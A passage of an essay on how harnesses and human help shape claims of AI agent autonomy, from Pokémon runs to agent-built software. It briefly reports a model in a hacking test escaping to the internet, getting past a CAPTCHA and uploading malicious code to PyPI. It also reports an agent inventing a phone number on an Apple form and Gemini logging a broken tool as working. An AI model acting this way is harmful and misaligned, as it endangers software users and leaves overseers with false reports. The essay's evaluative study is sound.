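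Agents therefore no longer need the mechanical help that GPT-4 needed in 2023, but these anecdotes leave some of the old questions open. Finn makes AI apps and posted the video of Henry's call himself. He had also told the agent about his goals, business and contacts, and viewers of the video cannot tell which of his instructions led to the call.

CAPTCHAs still cause trouble for AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published the transcript of a hacking test in which its model Mythos 5 got onto the open internet and set out to plant malicious code in PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed a user account, which required passing a CAPTCHA. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), writing the malicious code was easy, but hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages deal with the CAPTCHA. The model eventually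 uploaded its package.

Purpose-built software does better. In *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, Schneier (2026) quotes a study of a system that combines a specialised image detector with a general vision-language model. The system solved 85.4% of visual CAPTCHAs across 16 types, using only screenshots and ordinary mouse and keyboard input. Whether a 2026 agent needs a person to solve CAPTCHAs depends a great deal on its harness.

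### Asking "are you sure?" only after wrong answers

Readers of the TaskRabbit transcript can see the researcher's hint because ARC Evals printed it in red. A hint is much harder to notice when it looks like a neutral question.

Suppose an operator asks a model whether the capital of Tyrol is Graz, Linz, Salzburg or Innsbruck. The model guesses Graz. The operator, who knows the answer, asks, "Are you sure?" The model apologises and switches to Linz, so the operator asks again. The model then switches to Innsbruck, and the operator thanks it. Someone reading this exchange would think the model had reconsidered twice and corrected itself, with no help beyond a polite question.

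The operator supplied the whole answer. Choosing among four equally likely options takes two bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The first "are you sure?" rules out Graz and leaves three cities, which provides log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The second rules out Linz and provides log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. The thanks after Innsbruck rules out Salzburg and provides one more bit, for a total of two. A model that guesses at random but never repeats a rejected answer will be right 25% of the time without a follow-up, 50% with one, 75% with two and 100% with three.

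An operator who asks "are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, gives the model no information about which answers are wrong. Laban and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure? Challenging LLMs Leads to Performance Drops in The FlipFlop Experiment* (2023) by challenging ten language models on their answers to classification questions, whether or not the answers were correct. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The question seems to help a model when an informed person asks it, but it can make the model less accurate when it carries no information.

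### Kambhampati's argument and the repeated-prompting experiments

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected to informed prompting in *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (2023), an essay for Communications of the ACM. Many people had reported that GPT-4 could solve planning problems after some back and forth. Kambhampati argued that if the person knows which plans work, the model may only be guessing while the person steers it, perhaps unintentionally, towards a correct one. He called this a Clever Hans effect and said the person deserves the credit for the answer. The method also stops working when the person doesn't know the answer, which is when a capable model would be most useful.

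His group tested the argument by replacing the person with a computer program that checks answers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the fullest comparison. In one task, graph colouring, GPT-4 had to colour a set of points so that no two linked points shared a colour. It solved 16% of the problems on the first attempt. When it criticised and revised its own answers, its score fell to about 2%, because it rejected nearly all of its correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

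When the checking program decided whether an answer was right and sent GPT-4 back to try again, the score rose to a little under 40%. The improvement came from the program's ability to recognise a correct answer and stop, rather than from GPT-4 learning from the criticism. It made almost no difference whether the program listed the errors or only reported that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 also scored about 40% when the researchers had it answer each problem 15 times from scratch, with no feedback, and let the program pick out a correct answer if there was one. In an earlier version of the experiment, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati found that even the correctness of the criticism hardly mattered.

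*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern on easier questions. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to review its answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Its accuracy rose from about 76% to 90% when they used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was correct. Without the answer key, one round of review reduced its accuracy to 38%.

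These experiments support Kambhampati's claim about who was doing the checking. They give weaker support to the idea that the model contributes only guesses, at least if that means random guesses. A random colouring of a graph with ten points, twenty links and four available colours has roughly a one in 300 chance of being correct, so 15 random attempts would succeed about 5% of the time. GPT-4 did far better than that on its problems, so it must have narrowed the possibilities a good deal. In the Tyrol example, by contrast, the model contributed nothing.

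The content of feedback also mattered in another of the group's tasks, Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 40% of these problems at the first attempt and 55% with self-criticism. It solved 68% when allowed fifteen independent guesses and 87% when given feedback that identified the first error in a plan, so it evidently used that feedback. Such a result is good evidence of how the model performs with a reliable checker, an arrangement Kambhampati recommends, but poor evidence of how it performs alone.

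### Reasoning models

These results are all from models of 2023 and early 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Kambhampati's group tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). It solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems without any follow-up prompts, so guidance from an informed person can't explain its success. When the researchers disguised the same problems with meaningless names, it solved 52.8%, compared with about 5% for the best earlier model. It solved about 24% of a harder set that needed much longer plans.

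Later experiments examined whether reasoning models can use an informed prompt. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave models detailed feedback from a second model that had access to nearly complete correct solutions. The models improved, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning fell short of the accuracy that the feedback should have made possible. A model can evidently fail even when an operator who knows the answer reveals much of it.

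Liu and colleagues studied the sparser kind of prompt in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025). Models trained to solve problems in a single attempt often repeated a wrong answer when given another chance. The researchers then trained models using only messages such as "Let's try again" after wrong answers, and accuracy over several attempts rose by up to 14%. Training can therefore make a model better at using the same signal as in the Tyrol example. A high score over several attempts still depends on a person or program sending the message at the right time.

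Reasoning models also question their own answers without prompting, though this doesn't always help. In the September 2026 CAPTCHA transcript, the Claude model had to find the shape that didn't match the others. According to *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), it went over the same images repeatedly, wrote "Actually hmm, wait" and doubted its conclusions until the puzzle expired. No informed operator told it which answers to keep.

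## Language models playing Pokémon

A developer who writes what they know into a harness helps the model in every run, whereas an operator who asks "are you sure?" at the right moment helps it once. Viewers see the game but not the developer's help. Pokémon is a well-documented example because developers have streamed their agents playing it for months at a time and published some of their changes to the harnesses.

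In Pokémon role-playing games, the player explores towns, caves and mazes, trains a team of creatures, earns eight badges and then faces a final series of opponents. An average person takes about 26 hours to finish Pokémon Red. In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Red. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then streamed Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game.

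### What Claude and Gemini received in spring 2025

Both models received more information than the picture on the screen. Their harnesses ran the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, which let them read facts such as the player's position directly from the game's memory. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists what each system received in its early form. Claude got a screenshot, its location, the condition of its team and markings showing which squares it could walk on. It could also keep notes in files and use a navigation tool that walked to any square it picked on the screen. Gemini got a screenshot, the positions of objects and the properties of individual squares.

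Zhang's own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes further help. The harness gave Gemini a text version of a minimap that filled in as Gemini explored. Separate copies of Gemini, each with its own instructions, acted as helpers. One planned routes, for example by checking every square one step away, then two steps away, and so on until it reached the destination. Another worked out how to push the boulders in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. A third criticised Gemini's play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, using what the model had learned about the game in training. Zhang considered supplying an outside walkthrough but decided it would be unfair.

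The boulder helper is the clearest example of human knowledge built into a harness. Only someone who knew that the game had boulder puzzles and that Gemini was unreliable at solving them would have made it.

By mid-April 2025 Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions. Bradshaw (2025) argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that this did not make Gemini the better player. Both models read the screen badly, so Gemini's text labels and minimap gave it a significant advantage, though Claude arguably had the better navigation tool.

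An anonymous friend of Bradshaw's then ran both models and OpenAI's o3 on nearly the same harness. The resulting *Research Notes* (2025) express doubt that Gemini was meaningfully better under equal conditions. All three models usually failed to spot the stairs out of the first room. They needed coloured squares to tell floor from wall, and they made up a location when no text label named the current town. Some additions, such as markers on visited squares, barely helped, and letting the models draw their own maps probably made them worse. These were casual observations rather than measurements, but they suggest that a harness grows as its developer notices weaknesses and adds features to compensate.

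### What Zhang changed during the first run

Zhang kept changing the harness during Gemini's first run. In mid-April he added the route-planning helper, and Gemini then solved a maze it had previously failed to solve. When he noticed Gemini imagining routes between floors, he edited the prompt to discourage this. According to the running notes in *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, the prompt eventually included advice to use Surf, the move for crossing water, on long routes with water in the middle. Gemini won in May 2025 after about 106,500 actions and 816 hours.

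Viewers asked whether this was cheating, and Zhang said it was not. He wrote that the project was still in development and that his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and decisions, without giving it walkthroughs or instructions for particular areas. The one exception he admitted was telling Gemini to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key, which was necessary because of a bug in the game. He added that Claude's harness had gone through similar refinement before its stream began, and he asked people not to treat his project as a benchmark.

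This is mostly a good defence. Zhang told viewers what he was doing, and a harness developed in public contains no more human help than one developed in private. But general improvements and specific hints are harder to separate than he suggests. The Surf advice is phrased as a general rule, yet it matters in only a few places. Bradshaw also reports that Zhang once told Gemini directly to stay on one floor and solve its maze, although Gemini left anyway. The timing of a change can also give the agent information, because a developer who adds a tool when the agent gets stuck has already diagnosed the problem for it.

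Zhang responded more convincingly with a second run. He restarted the game on 22 May with Gemini's memory wiped, and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left it hopelessly stuck, in which case he would fix the harness and start again. Gemini finished in 36,801 actions and about 406 hours. This supports the claim that the model can complete the game with its harness. It is much weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because the harness still incorporated everything Zhang had learned from the first run. The improvement over that run can't be attributed to the harness alone either, since he had also switched to a newer version of Gemini.

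### Why hours, steps and actions do not compare

GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, while Gemini's run took 36,801 actions. This nearly sixfold difference is not a reliable measure of efficiency because, as Karten, Grigsby and colleagues point out, the projects had no shared definition of a "step", an "action" or a "turn". For example, the same twelve-square walk down a corridor would take twelve actions if the harness accepts one button at a time, three if it accepts five, and one if the model can call a navigation tool.

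Hours are also hard to compare, because the streamed harnesses froze the game while the model was thinking. The total therefore depends on how long the model reasoned and how quickly the AI company's servers responded. OpenAI's o3 took about 388 hours and 18,000 actions to finish Red. Gemini's second run took roughly as long but used twice as many actions, so o3 averaged about 78 seconds per action and Gemini about 40. Either o3 thought for longer or each of its actions contained more, but the totals can't show which.

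### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues organised a competition to replace such comparisons with common test conditions. In its long-play track, every agent plays the opening of Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym, with 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning lengthens the run. Agents see the screen and limited information about their team, but puzzle states, moving obstacles and items are hidden from them. The organisers record time and actions. They also classify each system by its tools, its memory, the information it gets about the game, the feedback it gets on its play, and whether anyone trained the model for the task.

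The organisers ran five models in one harness. Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human needed 1 hour 22 minutes. The harness mattered even more than the model. Without one, models completed effectively nothing, and in general-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code they lost track of their progress.

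Twenty-two teams submitted valid entries, and six finished the route. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes. It had a language model write scripts for each part of the game, then trained a neural network to imitate and improve on them. Deepest came fifth, in just over two hours, but used fewer steps than Heatz, 649 compared with 1,608.

Deepest described its agent as "fully autonomous", and nobody intervened during its run. But the team had given it a guidebook for each milestone, with advice such as choosing Mudkip as the first creature because it has an advantage over the first gym leader, and pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. Common test conditions gave the agents equal access to the game, but didn't equalise how much of the plan people had written beforehand.

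### Continual Harness

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could take over the developer's role. The paper starts from Zhang's streams. During the Blue run, people watched for Gemini's failures and rewrote its prompt and tools. For the next game, Yellow Legacy, Zhang replaced the specialised helpers with general tools for running code, defining new helpers and keeping notes, and Gemini built much of the harness itself. Gemini finished Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and Crystal in November.

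Without being asked, Gemini wrote a general tool for entering long button sequences and solved a switch puzzle by tabulating the possible settings. It also kept rewriting its battle helper during the final fights of Yellow Legacy, and beat the champion on the fourth attempt. People still repaired recurring failures between runs. Gemini spent days on one puzzle in Crystal because it had skipped a conversation containing the hint it needed.

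Gemini's own tools could also make things worse. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini tried to fly to the Power Plant, which the game does not allow. It wrote a tool to navigate the menu but called it in the wrong format, so the tool never ran. Gemini recorded that the tool was working and repeated the same call 842 times over three and a half hours. A developer watching the logs would probably have found the mistake much sooner.

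The automated version starts with a screenshot, a text map of the visible squares, the buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals a second copy of the model, called the Refiner, reads the recent play and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or a tool that keeps crashing. It then revises four parts of the harness: the prompt, the helper agents, the skills (reusable routines and programs) and the memory. The game continues from the same point, so the Refiner can also fix problems that appear only after many hours of play.

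Karten, Zhang and colleagues compared this self-refining harness with the same minimal harness without a Refiner, and with an expert harness that people had built by hand, which included a route finder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. They measured efficiency in individual button presses, so three buttons sent together counted as three presses. On both Red and Emerald, the self-refining harness closed more than half of the efficiency gap between the minimal and expert harnesses. Most of the remaining gap was inside gyms, where dialogue and long battles matter more than navigation.

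The benefit depended heavily on the model. On Emerald, Gemini Pro, the strongest model, reached 98% of the milestones with the minimal harness at a median cost of $215. With the Refiner it reached 100% for $130, so the Refiner mainly reduced the cost. The small Flash-Lite model reached 20% with the minimal harness and at most 13% with any self-refining version, so a model that plays badly also seems to repair its harness badly.

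Differences in the harness and the models may explain why Gemini Pro reached 98% when PokéAgent, published two months earlier, found that models without a harness made no progress. Gemini Pro's minimal harness included a text map, and the two studies did not test all the same models. A little help with seeing the screen may have been enough for a strong model.

The paper also examined the parts of the harness separately:

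- **Skills.** Agents with the minimal harness never used a navigation skill, while those with a Refiner used them hundreds of times. At first their routes cost nearly half as much again as the shortest path, but this soon fell to less than 10% extra. The paper attributes most of the overall improvement to the skill library, though agents never used most of the skills they wrote.
- **Helper agents.** These used roughly a tenth as many tokens as the main agent. They usually handed control back cleanly after navigation, dialogue and menu tasks.
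- **Memory.** Agents wrote many notes and rarely consulted them. Runs that inherited a memory from an earlier run used it more.
- **Continued refinement.** Some runs inherited a finished harness, and the researchers switched the Refiner off in half of these conditions. For navigation, leaving it on worked at least as well throughout.

The paper contradicts itself on the results of that last comparison for Red. According to the main text, agents with an inherited harness and continued refinement beat those starting from scratch at every milestone. According to the appendix, they fell behind after they stopped using their inherited helpers, eventually even behind the minimal harness. The Red result is therefore poor evidence that a refined harness carries over to a new run.

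The findings on skills, helpers and memory also come from logs of what agents used. The logs make it plausible that skills mattered most, but removing each part and rerunning the game would be stronger evidence, because an agent without skills might have relied more on its notes.

The paper describes the human as fully removed from the loop. This is true of the runs, but people had designed the Refiner to look for the kinds of failure they saw in Zhang's streams. They contributed a general method of repair instead of directions for a particular cave. That is a real reduction in help, although the method was tested on only two games, both Pokémon.

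In a further experiment, the researchers trained Google's smaller Gemma 4 models on the models' own play through the harness, while a stronger Gemini model corrected the worst stretches. The trained models got further in Pokémon Red. This kind of help becomes part of the model, so removing parts of the harness would not reveal it.

### Claude finishes with fewer aids

Claude beat Pokémon Red in May 2026. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the previous model, Opus 4.6, had spent months in Victory Road because it didn't recognise the floor switches that the boulders had to press. Hershey then gave Opus 4.7 one tool for zooming in and another for saving screenshots, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming. Hershey had also taken away some earlier aids, including a second copy of Claude that criticised its play.

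It is unclear how Opus 4.6 would have done with the new harness. Opus 4.7 could also queue longer sequences of button presses, so its lower step count is not a fair measure of improvement. Zhang's project also suggests that models were needing less help. In early 2026 Gemini beat Pokémon Blue without the minimap or the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, though it could still write its own route-finding programs.

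In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed, a remake of Red, "with a minimal, vision-only harness". The model received only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. It finished in just over 50 hours. GPT-5.5 took about an hour longer with a much heavier harness, and Opus 4.7 had needed 325 hours for Red. A language model can therefore now finish Pokémon without an elaborate harness. But Anthropic published neither its protocol nor the number of attempts, and it released short edited videos instead of the whole run, so viewers can't rule out selective reporting.

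Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, tried to check the result with a harness of about 800 lines of code. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns it summarised its history, and the harness then deleted the old screenshots. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and let the game run while the model thought. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This was a single run that reached one of eight badges, but Hu published the code, the logs and every frame the model saw.

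Fable 5 had evidently also learned the game's plot from its training data, which contains decades of guides that people wrote for other players. The logs show that at turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, 141 turns before the game mentioned that item. Hu's prompt had told the model not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon, but such an instruction doesn't remove the knowledge.

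For comparison, Hu ran Fable 5 with the same harness on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. The model spent 763 turns, including several restarts, without getting past one early route. Hu concludes that it played FireRed fluently because it had a more detailed memory of that game. This is plausible, but Crystal's route may be harder to read from the screen. A version of FireRed with a rearranged map would be a better test, because the graphics would be the same but the model's memory of the map would mislead it.

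Even Hu's harness contained some of its developer's experience. An earlier, smaller model had written in its notes that no direction worked, and kept acting on that note for more than 1,800 turns, so Hu added a rule to treat notes as guesses. In August Hu simplified the instructions about notes, deleted the advice on how many buttons to press, and ran Fable 5 on another game in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026). It progressed faster than in FireRed, and 2,000 decisions cost $93.87. Fable 5 apparently didn't need the deleted advice, though the change of game makes this uncertain.

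### A part of the product, or a cover for the model's weaknesses

People who followed these runs disagreed about their value. One commenter on Gemini's first victory argued that Zhang's changes were not cheating "in a practical sense", because companies that use AI also have developers who notice errors and add special handling for them. On this view, a harness is part of any usable product, and a test without one is artificial. Zhang defended the minimap similarly, saying that human players build a mental map as they go and that the harness made up for a model's inability to do so.

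Bradshaw and Hu wanted to know what the model could do by itself. Hu argued that a test with an elaborate harness, the software that connects the model to the game, measures the engineer's work along with the model's ability. Bradshaw wrote that Pokémon is a good benchmark only if models can manage mostly without specialised tools. If a model wins with a route finder and a tool for boulder puzzles, viewers may not realise that it can't find its way around a room without help.

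Both are right about different claims, but the commenter's argument is strongest for the parts of the harness that will also help with a customer's next task. A notes file or a zoom tool is useful in many jobs, while a tool for pushing boulders is useful only in tasks that involve pushing boulders. If the developer had to watch the agent fail at this task before building the harness, a customer with a new task may need a developer too.

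### Reading an ablation table

The table below shows the Emerald results from *Continual Harness* alongside robotics results from *Robo-Harness K1* (2026). In the robotics tests, the Astra model controlled a simulated robot, first using ordinary camera images and then with a harness that improved its perception. The Emerald figures are shares of the game's milestones reached, and the robot figures are success rates over 60 matched task configurations.

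| Task | Model | Simpler harness | Fuller harness | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Emerald | Gemini Pro | 98% | 100% | +2 |
| Pokémon Emerald | Gemini Flash | 77% | 80% | +3 |
| Pokémon Emerald | Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% | 3–13% | −7 to −17 |
| Simulated robot tasks | Astra | 63.3% | 93.3% | +30 |

Each difference in the table applies only to the model and task tested. Self-refinement slightly helped two Gemini models and hurt the third, so its effect depends on the model. The Flash row shows its best variant, which inherited a harness from an earlier run, while the Pro row shows a run from scratch. Gemini Pro also had only two points left to gain, and the table omits its large cost saving. In the robot tasks, the fuller harness lengthened the average run from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes because Astra made more rounds of observation and correction. Some of the 30-point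 difference may therefore come from the extra time.

Each component's contribution is harder to measure when components interact. Suppose an agent finishes a game in 10% of runs with neither a minimap nor a route finder, 15% with only the minimap, 10% with only the route finder, and 60% with both. Removing the minimap from the full harness lowers the completion rate by 50 percentage points, and removing the route finder lowers it by 45. These losses add up to 95 points, but the two components together add only 50. Each removal also eliminates the benefit of combining them, so adding the losses counts that benefit twice.

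The opposite happens when components can replace each other. If either one alone gives 60% and both together give 62%, removing either lowers the result by only two points, but removing both lowers it by 52. A reader who saw only the single removals might conclude that neither component matters.

The safest approach is to test every combination of components. Two components need four conditions, but ten need 1,024. If a complete game takes 50 hours, one run of each would take almost six years of playing time. A faster check is to add each component separately to the plain harness and remove each separately from the full one. In the first example, adding them separately gains 5 and 0 points, while removing them separately loses 50 and 45. Such a large gap between the gains and losses means the components depend on each other, so the developer should test them as a pair.

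## A web browser and an iPhone app built by agents

Researchers can rerun part of a Pokémon game with one tool removed, but few would repeat a two-week software project that cost $20,000. Outsiders have to judge such a project from what its developers disclose, and from the software itself if they can download it. In early 2026, the company Cursor had agents build a web browser, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had agents build a compiler, and a group of mostly academic researchers had an agent publish an iPhone app. All three projects became known for needing little or no human help, but their developers differed greatly in how much they disclosed about the help they gave.

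### Cursor's browser

Cursor makes AI coding tools. On 14 January 2026 it published a blog post about an experiment by its engineer Wilson Lin, who used hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to build a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor linked to the code and included a video of the result, but gave no instructions for running the browser and did not say whether it worked.

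Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced the project on X, where his post drew more than 6 million views. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes him as writing that the browser "kind of works". Her Fortune article also says that the agents ran for a week without any human intervention, and its headline includes the words "with no human help". Truell's quoted words describe only the browser's quality, and the statements about autonomy are Fortune's wording, although they may be a fair paraphrase of his.

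Even if nobody intervened that week, people had shaped the project beforehand. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Cursor first gave all the agents equal status, and only two or three worked effectively. Cursor then reorganised them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role as setup only, which fits the claim that a model can do the task with its harness.

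The cost is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the project used about 3 billion tokens, which would cost between $10,000 and $50,000, but Cursor's post mentioned trillions of tokens. The larger figure may include other experiments.

Programmers who downloaded the code had trouble compiling it (translating it into instructions a processor can carry out). In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 errors and found no version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor's automatic checks had also been failing, but changes had gone into the code anyway. The developer concluded that the browser had apparently never worked, and that Cursor had implied a success without quite claiming one.

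The second conclusion was fair, but the first probably went too far. Hundreds of agents were changing the code at once, so 100 versions may cover only a short period, and the video suggests that some version had run. Cursor soon added build instructions. Simon Willison, the developer who live-blogged OpenAI's 2024 conference, followed them on 19 January and got a working browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), he reports that Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign, and that his own blog was legible, with a closing quotation mark repeated several times. He was surprised that agents had produced something so capable so soon.

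It is unclear who got the code to compile. The episode was an embarrassing delay if the agents did it themselves. But if Cursor's engineers did, the browser that Willison tried was partly their work, and the week without intervention had produced something less complete. A dated record of human changes would show which happened, but it can't be determined from the working browser.

It is also unclear how much of the browser the agents wrote themselves, since programmers can assemble one from existing parts. Willison thought the obvious glitches ruled out a new window around somebody else's rendering engine (the part of a browser that turns code into a visible page), but they don't rule out smaller borrowed parts. He also found official web specifications in the project's files, so the agents could look up how a browser should behave. A human team would use the same documents, but their existence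 makes building a browser an easier test of autonomy than building a product nobody has specified.

When asked about the browser's quality, Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", but that earlier models could not have done as well.

### One person and one agent

Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes tried building a browser with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and about 20,000 lines of code. Cursor's project had by then grown to about 1.6 million lines. The new browser was written in Rust and used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. It displayed Willison's blog with everything in the right place except for one missing picture.

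The comparison shows that a million lines of code are poor evidence of achievement, since a program one-eightieth the size displayed the same blog about as well. It doesn't prove that one engineer was worth hundreds of agents. Lin was testing whether many agents could coordinate, while embedding-shapes was trying to build a small browser, and nobody ran the two browsers through the same tests.

The name of the small project, one-agent-one-browser, doesn't mention a person, but Willison credited "a talented engineer" with directing the agent. The browser is evidence of what a person and an agent can do together. To learn how much the engineer contributed, someone would have to run the same agent for three days without human help.

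### Carlini's C compiler

Carlini's project, which he wrote about on 5 February 2026, was better documented. He wanted a compiler, the program that does the translating described above, for the programming language C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that he ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux 6.9, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor. It could also compile the video game Doom, and it passed 99% of most standard compiler tests.

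Carlini says his agents worked "without active human intervention", but also writes that he spent most of his effort designing the environment they worked in. The table lists what he supplied, with a judgement on whether an outsider who heard that agents had built the compiler by themselves would consider each item help.

| What Carlini supplied | What it did | Would a stranger call it help? |
|---|---|---|
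| A restart loop | Began a new session whenever one ended | No |
| A system for claiming tasks | Stopped two agents from doing the same job | No |
| Short test reports and a quick test option | Kept agents from drowning in output or spending hours on tests | Slightly |
| Specialist roles | Assigned agents to duplicate code, speed, design and documentation | Partly |
| Existing test suites | Revealed which programs the compiler got wrong | Partly |
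| New tests based on observed failures | Pointed agents to mistakes Carlini had noticed | Yes |
| A comparison with another compiler | Located the files the new compiler got wrong | Yes |

The loop restarts an agent that would otherwise stop and wait for a person. It contains no knowledge of compilers and would work the same way on an unrelated task. Test suites are harder to classify. Any professional writing a compiler would use them, but they also break a huge task into thousands of small ones with clear answers, and somebody had to find good suites. Carlini warns that if the tests are flawed, Claude will solve the wrong problem.

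The comparison with another compiler is the clearest case of human help. When the agents moved from small programs to Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini worked out why and wrote a new test program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again to narrow down the faulty ones. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

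This kind of search can find one faulty file among 1,024 in ten tests, if each test halves the number of suspects. GCC showed where a bug was, and the agents still had to work out the repair, which is a large part of the job. But a human diagnosed the problem and devised the way round it after 16 agents had failed to do so.

Carlini also changed the tests during the project. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. If the two weeks count as one run, his changes were interventions, even though he wrote none of the compiler's code and answered no questions from agents. Joel Zhang similarly added tools to his Pokémon harness during Gemini's first game.

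Carlini had also given the same project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it could not compile any large real program. The improvement with Opus 4.6 is some evidence that the model mattered as well as the harness, though he doesn't say that he kept the harness the same.

Carlini was open about the compiler's faults. The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. For one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the code it generated came to more than 60 kilobytes, exceeding the 32-kilobyte limit, so it calls GCC instead. In the demonstration video, GCC's tools also handled the last two steps of building a program, because Claude's versions were still unreliable. Carlini's article discloses this, though nothing in the video does.

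Outsiders could check much of the project because Carlini published the code and its history. Kapoor and colleagues mention a complaint that the compiler failed on "hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes. Passing thousands of tests evidently did not guarantee that the compiler would work on someone else's computer. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, read the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from Lattner's review is that design matters more when AI automates coding. That fits this project, in which Carlini designed the tests and Claude wrote the compiler.

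Some retellings kept more of this than others. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) put the qualification in its headline. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* ended its headline with "With Zero Human Input", which contradicts Carlini's account.

### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could get software past an official reviewer, which neither the browser nor the compiler had to do. In the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to obtain security certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's forms and respond to the reviewers. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose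 harness.

The researchers defined success as publication of the app. They planned to count every intervention and separate the unavoidable ones from those caused by the agent's limitations. The agent could ask for help at any time. They told it that unnecessary requests would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They checked on it once a day. They had run two rehearsals beforehand, and setting up the accounts, permissions and logging took about eight hours of human work and $50.

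The agent took 45 minutes and about $25 to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy and submit everything to Apple. It then spent ten days and about $975 checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers caused much of this expense by shortening OpenClaw's normal interval between checks from 30 minutes to five. Partway through, without being told to, the agent delegated the checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

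According to Kapoor and colleagues, people intervened five times. They logged in to the Apple developer account, approved a security prompt that Apple prevents software from clicking, restarted OpenClaw after a crash and gave permission to release the app. The fifth time, the agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it had already been given. Kapoor and colleagues considered only this last intervention avoidable.

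The agent also made an error that needed no intervention, so counting interventions missed it. While filling in Apple's form, the agent invented a phone number from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers for one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered this only when they examined the logs. They suspect that the agent wanted to avoid asking for help because they had told it how they would judge it. If so, counting interventions may have encouraged the error.

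Kapoor and colleagues attribute the crash to infrastructure rather than to the agent, and acknowledge that this was a judgement call. That classification is reasonable if the question is what Claude can do. But a customer who uses Claude with OpenClaw would still have to restart it, so the crash should count as a failure in any claim about the model with its harness.

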